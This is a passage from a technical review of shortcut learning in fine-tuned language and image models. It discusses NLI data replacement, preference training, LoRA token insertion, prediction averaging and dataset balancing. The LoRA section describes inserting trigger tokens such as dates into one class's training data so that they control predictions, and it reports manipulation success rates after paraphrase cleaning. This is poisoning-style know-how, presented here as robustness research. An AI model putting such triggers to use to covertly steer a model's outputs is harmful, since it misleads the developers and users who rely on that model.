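Even after these losses, the large models did much better than older ones. RoBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, scored 92.6% on SNLI but only 42.6% on the challenging sets. This comparison is somewhat unfair to RoBERTa, because people wrote two Adversarial NLI rounds to fool that model. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the large models may also have seen some of the test sets during pre-training.

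### Replacing 15% of the training data

Providers charge for fine-tuning by the amount of data, about $5 for 10,000 pairs with GPT-4o-mini. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept the total fixed and replaced up to 500 pairs for each of the three labels, or 15% of the data. They removed old pairs at random and chose or made new ones in five ways:

- Uncertain: the fine-tuned model labels another 10,000 SNLI pairs, and the developer adds those with the highest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each label. Entropy is highest when the model considers all three labels equally likely.
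- Difficult: the original model rates the difficulty of each labelled pair from 1 to 10, and the developer adds the highest-rated pairs.
- Misclassified: the developer adds pairs that the fine-tuned model labels differently from SNLI.
- Concatenated: the developer joins three hypotheses written for the same premise. The result is a contradiction if any part is one. Otherwise it is neutral if any part is neutral, and entailed if all parts are entailed.
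- Synthetic: the original model writes new pairs on 51 subjects and styles, such as a legal contract or orders on a submarine. Simple pairs have a one-sentence premise. Complex ones have a four-sentence premise, and most of their hypotheses draw on more than one of the sentences.

The researchers kept a synthetic pair only if the model gave it the same label in eight separate attempts. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over five training runs:

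| Replacement data | SNLI | Challenging sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Random SNLI pairs | 92.6% | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| Uncertain | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Difficult | 92.7% | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Misclassified | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Concatenated | 92.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Synthetic, simple | 92.5% | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| Synthetic, complex | 92.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% |

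None of the replacements lowered SNLI accuracy by more than 0.2 points, whereas some earlier models lost much more in-distribution accuracy when trained only on challenge examples. But the gains on the challenging sets were small, and the best method recovered little more than a quarter of what GPT-4o-mini had lost through fine-tuning.

Stacey and colleagues conclude that harder training examples help on harder tests, but this conclusion depends heavily on one test set. When they repeated the experiment with 20 training runs, uncertain pairs raised accuracy on the challenging sets from 59.6% to 60.5%, a statistically significant gain. About four fifths of that gain came from the cause-and-effect set, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. That set has only two labels, so guessing would score 50%. Nearly all of the gain from the concatenated pairs also came from this set.

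Synthetic data had a clearer effect. Simple pairs restored accuracy on the easier sets to its level before fine-tuning, but lowered it on the challenging ones. Complex pairs improved accuracy on both. With Gemini, they raised it from 65.9% to 68.7% on the challenging sets and from 81.4% to 83.5% on the easier ones. But the accuracy of Cohere's Command R on the challenging sets fell from 59.5% to 58.2% after training on complex pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written.

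The synthetic pairs probably helped on the easier sets by adding variety that photo captions lack. When the original data came from the more varied MNLI, simple synthetic pairs made almost no difference on these sets. The new subjects did not have to match the test, since pairs written for MNLI's own genres helped no more on MNLI than pairs on other subjects.

Replacing more of the data gave mixed results. When uncertain pairs made up 15%, 30% and 45% of the training set, accuracy on the challenging sets was 61.1%, 59.4% and 60.2% respectively. Accuracy on the easier sets rose from 80.3% to 81.3%. Results on the cause-and-effect set varied by several points between runs, so the best share remains unclear.

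### Label errors among the hardest examples

Misclassified pairs seem a natural place to look for counterexamples, and retraining on similar examples had worked for Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. To find out why misclassified pairs did not help GPT-4o-mini, Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 pairs from each source. They rated the difficulty of each pair and checked whether they agreed with its label:

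| Source of the pairs | Average difficulty (1 to 10) | Label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI data | 3.8 | 4% |
| Synthetic, simple | 3.4 | 4% |
| Synthetic, complex | 4.5 | 12% |
| Difficult | 4.4 | 16% |
| Uncertain | 5.3 | 24% |
| Misclassified | 5.9 | 54% |

Simple arithmetic predicts that close to 54% of a good model's apparent mistakes on SNLI are errors in the labels. A model with 92.5% accuracy disagrees with about 750 of 10,000 labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a good model will still answer most of those 400 pairs correctly. These correct answers count as mistakes, and training on the pairs teaches the model to give wrong answers.

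The problem gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer real errors while the number of label errors stays the same. Human checkers had found a similar rate in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI.

The average also combines gains and losses. Misclassified pairs raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the cause-and-effect set but lowered it by 4.5 points on the set that requires drawing conclusions from hints. Developers cannot simply discard every pair on which the model and the label disagree, because the gain on the challenging sets disappeared when Stacey and colleagues kept only uncertain pairs that the model had labelled correctly. Some of the useful pairs were apparently among those the model got wrong, mixed in with the label errors.

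Checking labels did help with complex synthetic pairs. Requiring eight attempts to agree raised accuracy on the challenging sets from 58.6% to 60.9%.

### Supervised and preference training

Developers of chat models also train them on comparisons between responses. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested whether this makes shortcuts more or less harmful. They compared three methods:

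- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a good response.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, without pairs. Its formula draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

For each pair, DPO minimises

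−log σ(*β* [log (*π*(chosen) / *π₀*(chosen)) − log (*π*(rejected) / *π₀*(rejected))])

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, *π₀* is the probability that the starting model gave it, *β* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Anything that separates chosen from rejected responses can help the model reduce this loss, including an irrelevant word.

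Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one document dataset, good answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, the good response was always "no answer". In one set of maths problems, an extra instruction such as "divide it by 20" kept every correct answer between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then with it in 90%:

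| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Maths: particular words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Documents: particular words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: dates | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
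| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the other two instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both rates.

The most harmful pattern was "no answer", because a model that learns to give this response everywhere will fail on every question that has an answer. Accuracy fell the most in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, dropping from 47.2% to 7.0% after SFT. By contrast, a model can add an irrelevant date and still answer correctly, so stable accuracy on the word and date tasks does not prove that the models ignored those patterns.

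Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are often more robust on maths, while SFT does better on questions about documents. This is hard to judge because SFT ran for three passes through the data and the other methods for one, and SFT's learning rate was four to seven times as high. DPO's results may have changed little between the two rates partly because DPO changed the model less overall. The paper doesn't give the models' scores before training, which would help to settle this.

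These results also show that balancing the data does not always help. Cutting the pattern from 90% to 10% of the examples would have fixed SFT's failure on the "no answer" task, but it would have lowered accuracy on the range-restricted maths task by about ten points. Shuieh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### One inserted token

Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers training can adjust. A rank-1 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

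In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a shortcut can take over such a model. They inserted tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, into training examples of one class only. In the simplest case, they added one date, such as "2014-09-25", at a random place in every film review of that class. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their class:

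| Training data | Test reviews labelled class 0 | Test reviews labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every class 0 review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every class 1 review | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date therefore determined about 98% of the predictions, even though the correction had rank 64 and was large enough to represent more than the date.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, can also cause shortcut learning, as LoRA can. Sun and Troitskii used it in a similar experiment, adding a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones. On a test set where the marker no longer predicted the opinion, a model with half a billion parameters scored about 51%, compared with 87% before fine-tuning.

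Mateos Salles and colleagues also varied the share of the chosen class that carried the token, from 25% to 100%. They measured reliance on the token by testing each model on clean examples and on examples with tokens inserted as in training. The accuracy gap between the two tests grew with this share. With one token per example, the gap grew with rank too, even when only a quarter to a half of the examples contained the token.

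The gap grows with the share of texts that contain tokens partly because of how it is measured. The test set has tokens in the same share of one class as the training set, so at a higher share the tokens can help the model label more test texts. With two classes and tokens in half of one class, the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) cannot exceed 25 points. For a model that already labels 95% of that class correctly, it cannot exceed 1.25 points. Llama-3-8B had a gap of about 0.9 points when tokens made up 10% of the text in half of one class. This small gap does not show that the model would still label a text correctly if a date appeared in the wrong class. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points under similar conditions.

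When inserted tokens made up 10% of the text, higher ranks usually reduced the gap. For the smallest model (22 million parameters), the gap after 500 training steps was 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3 points, which means much of the apparent benefit of a higher rank came from faster learning.

Lowering the share of examples with tokens provides counterexamples in only one direction. Reviews of the chosen class without a date are intended-only examples, but the training data never included a date in a review of the other class. A model could label every training example correctly by following the date where there was one and judging the review where there was none. Such a model would score well on clean reviews but mislabel reviews of the other class when someone added a date. Adding dates equally often to both classes would remove the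 association, but Mateos Salles and colleagues did not test this.

Cleaning the text by having other language models paraphrase it cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate the model from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing worked well for markup and exclamation marks, but it often kept dates, names and numbers, which look like part of the meaning. In eight settings where most of the inserted tokens remained, the manipulation succeeded 62% to 85% of the time.

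### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

If a developer knows the shortcut, balanced training data can remove much of its influence from a model with billions of parameters. Matton and colleagues used such data as a reference for their method of averaging predictions. They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks:

- In maths grading, the model judges whether a solution is correct. The shortcut is a final sentence with the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect".
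- In occupation classification, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. The shortcut is the person's gender.

In the biased training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The opinions in the maths data were similarly strongly associated with the labels. The test data reversed both associations. In the balanced training data, each gender and each opinion was equally common under both labels.

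Averaging requires no further training. An editor produces one version of each input for every value of the shortcut, such as a biography of a man and the same biography of a woman. The fine-tuned model makes a prediction for each version, and the final answer is the average of these predictions.

Suppose the job description in a biography makes "paralegal" 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. In the biased data, women were 19 times as common among paralegals as among attorneys. A model that has learned this ratio exactly multiplies the odds by 19 for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man, so it predicts "paralegal" with 98.7% probability for a woman and 17.4% for a man. The average of the two is 58%, whichever gender the original biography had. This still favours "paralegal", but with less confidence than the job description justifies.

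Matton and colleagues prove that, under these idealised conditions, equal weights always rank inputs as well as any predictor that ignores the shortcut can. They also tried weighting each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text, which can also correct the confidence. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost always backwards. Training used either the answer alone or all the text, including the input.

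| Method | Maths, answer only | Occupation, answer only | Maths, all text | Occupation, all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Biased data, equal weights | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Biased data, probability weights | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

When models were trained on the answer alone, averaging did as well as balanced data on occupations but not on maths. When they were trained on all the text, averaging did slightly better than balanced data on maths. Each result is a mean over six models, each trained once, so small differences may be due to chance. Balanced data gave more accurate confidence levels in most comparisons.

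Even before fine-tuning, the models scored only 0.113 on the reversed test because they already tended to agree with the user. The maths shortcut therefore did not come only from the biased fine-tuning data. Averaging with equal weights raised the score to 0.609, which shows that balanced fine-tuning can counteract a shortcut from earlier training.

Both methods require the developer to identify the shortcut. To balance the data, the developer must know the shortcut's value in each training example and have enough examples of every combination of shortcut value and label. Matton and colleagues had so few biographies of male paralegals that they had to create some by editing biographies of women. Averaging predictions requires no labelled data, but the developer needs a list of the shortcut's possible values and an editor that can change them without changing anything relevant to the label.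 This is easy when the shortcut is an opinion or a gender, but it would be much harder to change how many words a hypothesis shares with its premise without altering its meaning.

### Trimming the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii change the fine-tuned model itself, without further training. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to split each matrix of differences into components. They then add only the largest components back to the original weights. They hypothesize that the large components hold most of the broad task knowledge, while the small ones hold most of the reliance on shortcuts.

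They tested this on models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, using four datasets. In all twelve combinations, trimming reduced the accuracy gap between examples where the shortcut works and those where it fails, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The reductions in the gap ranged from 23% to 68%, with the largest on CivilComments. The abstract claims a reduction of up to five times on that dataset, but 68% is only about threefold.

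Trimming requires access to the weights before and after fine-tuning, but no information about the shortcut. However, Sun and Troitskii chose how much to trim for each model and dataset by measuring the gap, which requires test examples sorted by whether the shortcut works on them. The best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components. Because they selected the cut-off that gave the largest reduction, the published figures may be too optimistic for new data.

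The gap may be smaller partly because discarding some of the update moves the model back towards its original state. This clearly happened with the film reviews with a marker, where fine-tuning had taught the model only the shortcut. Accuracy rose from 51% towards the original 87% as the researchers discarded more of the update. On a task where fine-tuning had taught the model something useful, discarding that much would remove the useful learning too, and a developer could not tell where to stop without examples where the shortcut fails.

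## Shortcuts the added data do not cover

A fine-tuning dataset usually contains several shortcuts, and the added examples break, or "cover", only some of them. A shortcut they miss may stay as it was, and breaking the others can make it more harmful.

### Moving the misleading sentence

An early retraining experiment had very narrow coverage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) wrote a program that turns a question into a misleading sentence for Adversarial SQuAD. It replaces some of the question's words with opposites or similar names, takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, and combines the altered question and fake answer into a statement. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

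They generated one such sentence for every training question, put it at the end of the passage, and trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered passages together. These are its F1 scores:

| Test passages | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD plus altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Misleading sentence at the start, with new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

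The two altered tests were equally hard for the ordinary model. Retraining raised the score by 35.6 points on one but only 4.9 on the other. Jia and Liang concluded that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean" for any person. They changed the sentence's position and the fake answers together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. In-distribution accuracy fell by less than a point, so it did not reveal the problem.

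### Two shortcuts in one picture

The misleading sentences all targeted one shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens when a dataset has two shortcuts and the developer corrects only one. They made a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding an object beside each car. The model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each independently match the type of car in 95% of training images. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

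Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with several corrections that use labels for one or both shortcuts. One discards images until every combination of car type and shortcut is equally common. Another keeps all the images but gives more weight to whichever combination has the highest error. The accuracies below follow from the gaps they report:

| Correction | Original source | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
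|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Discard images to balance background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Discard images to balance object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Discard images to balance both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Reweight by background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Reweight by object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Reweight by both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

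Balancing the background made the model far less accurate on images where the object misled, and balancing the object made it less accurate on images where the background misled. Some of this loss comes from the smaller training set, since balancing one shortcut by discarding images leaves about 10% of them, and balancing both leaves about 1%. But reweighting, which discards no images, shows the same pattern with smaller losses. Accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead rose in every case.

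*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* reports that correcting for badly chosen groups can be worse than doing nothing. Its analysis suggests that a gap in accuracy between two groups is not enough reason to balance the data by those groups.

The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues discovered that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, have a watermark in Chinese characters. Putting a similar watermark on every test image cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model labelled some other objects as cartons. Adding watermarks to random training images removed most of this loss but hardly changed the model's reliance on texture or background.

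Altering the texture or background of the training images seemed to strengthen the watermark shortcut. The gain in carton accuracy from a watermark grew from 30 to 36 percentage points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images.

Pre-training on more data did not remove the watermark shortcut either. CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, was still 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when they had a watermark, even without fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its pre-training data also contain watermarked cartons.

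Li and colleagues reduced several shortcuts at once by training a separate final layer for each type of edit, with a further classifier to set how much each layer counts. On UrbanCars, a misleading background then lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, a misleading object by 2.7, and both together by 5.9. The method needs no shortcut labels, but the developer must know every type of shortcut in advance.

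### A hidden shortcut in text

Language models show a similar shift. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) trained BERT on six artificial tasks, each with an intended feature and two shortcuts. The first shortcut was a particular word or number that went with a label, and the second was a match between words or numbers in the two halves of the input. They corrected only for the first and treated the second as hidden.

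Their corrections changed the training procedure and added no data, but one closely resembles adding counterexamples. It gives each example a weight proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model relying only on the targeted shortcut assigns to the correct label. Suppose the shortcut is right in 95 of 100 examples and this model always gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.95. Those 95 examples each get a weight of 0.05, and the five counterexamples each get 0.95. Each group then has a total weight of 4.75, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

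The table shows how often BERT's answer agreed with each shortcut before and after this reweighting. If a shortcut had no influence, they would agree about 50% of the time. The last column gives accuracy on examples that contain neither shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
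| Compare two sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check whether a sum has certain factors | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Judge statements with "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

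A developer who tested only for the targeted shortcut would count all six corrections as successes, but BERT had switched to the hidden shortcut. The switch was most complete on tasks where BERT could not learn the intended feature. On the logic task, BERT could answer almost every question without a shortcut, yet it still followed the hidden one about 90% of the time.

Some of this increase could occur even if BERT gave the hidden shortcut no more weight than before. A weaker shortcut has little chance to affect the answers while a strong one determines 98% of them, but it starts to determine them once the strong one is gone. Ravichander and colleagues measured only BERT's behaviour, so their figures are consistent with either a larger weight or the same weight with less competition.

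Another correction, which combines BERT with a model that uses only the targeted shortcut, increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. A correction that lowers BERT's confidence on shortcut examples increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, but it also removed less of the targeted shortcut. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes a similar problem in large language models, where reducing one social bias can worsen other, untargeted ones.

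### The loss of accidental support

Alavi explains these shifts with the linear model from the earlier worked examples, in which each feature adds a weighted vote for a label. The weight, which Alavi calls the feature's salience, is ln(*u* / (1 − *u*)), where *u* is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label. The analysis assumes that the features make errors independently and that the developer edits every training input by setting the covered shortcuts at random and keeping the label. The weight of each covered shortcut then falls to zero, and the weights of all other features stay the same.

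Suppose the intended feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 80%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The margin is the total vote for the correct label minus the total vote against it, so the model is right when the margin is positive. These are the margins for inputs where the intended feature is right, calculated from unrounded saliences:

| Covered | Neither shortcut misleads | Only A misleads | Only B misleads | Both mislead | In-distribution accuracy |
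|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.53 | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 | 96.7% |
| B | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 | 95% |
| A | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |

A and B are both shortcuts, but B happens to point to the right label on inputs where only A is misleading. Before any edits, the intended feature and B together outweigh A on these inputs by 0.64. Covering B removes its contribution, so A then outweighs the intended feature by 0.75, even though the weight on A has not changed.

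Covering B alone corrects none of the errors in these four groups and adds new ones. Covering A alone makes the answers in all four groups correct, because the intended feature outweighs B on its own. Covering B as well widens the smallest margin from 0.81 to 2.20 but changes no answers in these groups.

In general, covering a shortcut makes a right answer wrong if the shortcut supported that answer and the answer's margin was no larger than the shortcut's salience. But the smallest margin across all the groups never falls as coverage grows. Once the intended feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, the model answers correctly whenever that feature gives the right answer. A developer can therefore reach this point with the fewest edits by covering the most salient shortcuts first.

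Most developers mix edited examples with original ones, which weakens a covered shortcut but does not eliminate its influence on the model's output. When Alavi edited half of the inputs in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, but the covered shortcuts kept some influence.

The analysis comes from a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped formulate the theorems, draft the proofs and run the experiments. A reader can check the two-shortcut example by hand because it needs only addition. In simulations of the linear model, 99.4% of accuracy changes were in the predicted direction.

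### Wrongly labelled edits

An edit that should change only a shortcut sometimes changes the intended feature too. If the developer keeps the old label, the edited example teaches the model that the intended feature is unreliable. Suppose the feature agrees with the label in a share *p* of the original examples, and a share *δ* of the edits are wrongly labelled in this way. The feature then agrees with the label in a share

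*p*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *p*)*δ*

of the edited examples, which lowers its salience.

In the two-shortcut example with A covered, the intended feature must stay more reliable than B, which is right 80% of the time. The intended feature's reliability falls from 90% to 80% when *δ* is 12.5%, so *δ* must be below that. With both shortcuts covered, *δ* must be below 50%. With only B covered, no error rate is low enough, because A is already more reliable than the intended feature. Better coverage therefore allows more mistakes in the edits. Machine-made data can have error rates near 12.5%. Stacey and colleagues found label errors in 12% of their complex synthetic pairs, although these were new examples and not edits.

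A single wrongly labelled edit can be enough to make the model rely on uncovered shortcuts if every feature is otherwise perfectly reliable and the model trains until it fits every example. In that edit, the intended feature indicates the true label, while the uncovered shortcuts match the old label, which the developer kept. A linear model can fit both this edit and the correct ones only by relying on the uncovered shortcuts. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. One correct counterexample to an uncovered shortcut would make the model give the intended feature some weight again. Penalising large weights also gave the model some tolerance for errors.

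### Tests on image networks

Real networks are not linear, so Alavi tested the predictions on images with known shortcuts. One test added four artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 99.2% in-distribution accuracy but scored 0% on its worst combination of misleading shortcuts. When the added data covered all four, accuracy on the worst combination averaged 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that the network could reach from the animals alone.

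Alavi trained networks for every possible set of covered shortcuts and compared their accuracy on every combination of misleading shortcuts. Of the accuracy changes large enough to distinguish from chance, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered shortcut had been supporting the right answer and an uncovered shortcut was still misleading.

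One prediction was that covering another shortcut would not affect images on which every misleading shortcut was already covered, but accuracy on these images fell by 8.5 points. The network often misclassified the animal itself, and some of the shortcuts had been correcting those errors.

Alavi then added four more shortcuts, but the added data covered only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new shortcuts were misleading. Of the 15 combinations of the new shortcuts, 11 showed a clear drop and none showed a gain. Protection therefore did not extend to unrelated shortcuts. The partial transfer to withheld HANS categories is a different case, because many of those constructions break the same overlap rule.

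In another test, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet had to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The shortcuts were the background and a watermark.

| Covered | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | improves | 97.3% → 93.5% | 66.5% → 93.4% |
| Watermark | 91.9% → 86.2% | improves | 66.5% → 85.8% |

Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The trade-off was much milder than in the network trained from scratch, probably because pre-training had already made the birds themselves easy to recognise.

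When the edits covered only the background, a 5% labelling error rate reduced accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The networks tolerated more errors with full coverage, as predicted, but the original formula overestimated how many. Alavi corrected it for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird only after seeing this result. The cat and dog networks got gradually worse as errors increased, with no sharp threshold.

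In a language experiment, Alavi rewrote MNLI examples in 12 ways and tested the trained models on HANS. Using all 12 kinds of rewriting raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while letting an automatic procedure choose among them raised it to 62.8% at most. The 5.7-point gain from using all 12 was still far smaller than the gains from examples that target the overlap rule.

### Higher scores with the shortcut intact

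Out-of-distribution accuracy can improve even when a model still relies on a shortcut, because the out-of-distribution dataset may contain the same shortcut. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues tested this in *Think Twice* (2023) on question-answering models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They chose seven features of SQuAD questions that might serve as shortcuts, such as the position of the answer, its length, and the number of words the question shares with the passage.

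For each feature, they split the test questions into two groups, for example those with short answers and those with long ones. They measured the model's accuracy on repeated samples from each group, and used the gap between the groups, minus an allowance for sampling error, to estimate how much the model relied on the feature. Because one group might be harder, they also measured the gap for human annotators.

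Methods designed to weaken a chosen shortcut often reduced the gap but did not raise out-of-distribution accuracy, which sometimes fell. In other cases, reliance on a shortcut and out-of-distribution accuracy both rose. Models trained on different question-answering datasets relied on the same features to a similar degree, which suggests that the datasets share these shortcuts.

In the earlier example with one shortcut, balancing the data lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% wherever the shortcut still held. If a new dataset has the same shortcut, the balanced predictor will do worse there, although it no longer depends on the shortcut.

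Kaushik and colleagues judged adversarial data mainly by how accurate models trained on it were on other datasets, where they often did badly. But Mikula and colleagues found that training on AdversarialQA, which Bartolo and colleagues collected, was among the most effective ways to reduce reliance on the known shortcuts. Both findings can be true, because accuracy on other questions is a different measure from how much accuracy depends on particular features.

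### Balancing every simple feature

If correcting a few shortcuts leaves the others in place, a developer could try to remove every simple correlation from the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that tests of language understanding should meet this standard. In their view, no single word should reveal anything about the label, even when the connection seems reasonable. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also understands it in a sarcastic or negated sentence. For a task with two labels, the condition is

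*P*(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

Writers with even a slight bias will violate it. Suppose that, when a writer thinks of a negative example containing "amazing", they discard it with probability *r* and think of another. Without this bias, half of the examples containing the word would be positive. The writer keeps all of those but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones, so the positive share becomes

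1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 10%, about 52.6% of the remaining examples are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that share unchanged but makes the excess over 50% easier to detect. With 100 examples containing the word, the excess is about half a standard error and looks like chance, but with 10,000 it is more than five standard errors.

Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of such correlations in SNLI, including some for ordinary words like "for", "to" and "near". The correlations affected an ALBERT model trained on the dataset. When the researchers gave the model a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty, it assigned a label an average of 8 to 15 percentage points more probability if the word was strongly correlated with that label than if it was weakly correlated.

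*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing single words cannot solve the problem, because stronger models will exploit ever smaller correlations, including those between labels and combinations of words. Suppose a dataset has four reviews, with "good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. The combination "not bad" still does, as it should. But a meaningless combination could predict the label just as well, and removing every predictive combination would leave the model nothing to learn.

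The paper also objects that complete balance would remove useful knowledge about how the world usually is and how people usually write. Gardner and colleagues partly agree. They think a system for sorting real film reviews should use the word "amazing", and they would remove the word's correlation with positive reviews only when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how language expresses an opinion.

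The disagreement therefore depends on what the model is for, which can't be determined from a dataset's statistics. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* cites an analysis by Eisenstein from the same year, which concluded that people need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are spurious. The paper recommends reconsidering whether to build large training sets at all.

### Why data alone cannot identify a shortcut

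Some methods try to find unknown shortcuts automatically, but training data alone cannot show which feature is the shortcut. In the stars and moons example, shape and position both predict every label. The training pictures could be exactly the same whether shape or position determines the label, so a training method has no information for choosing between them. When a star appears in a moon's usual corner, the correct label is "star" if shape determines it and "moon" if position does.

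Alavi proves a more general version of this result for features that are only partly reliable. Li and colleagues also point out that no method can remove unknown shortcuts without further assumptions. Changing an image's background while keeping its label adds the information that backgrounds do not matter. In adversarial collection, writers and checkers supply this kind of information through their labels. Many rounds of collection can weaken shortcuts that nobody has named, but only if the writers find inputs where those shortcuts fail.

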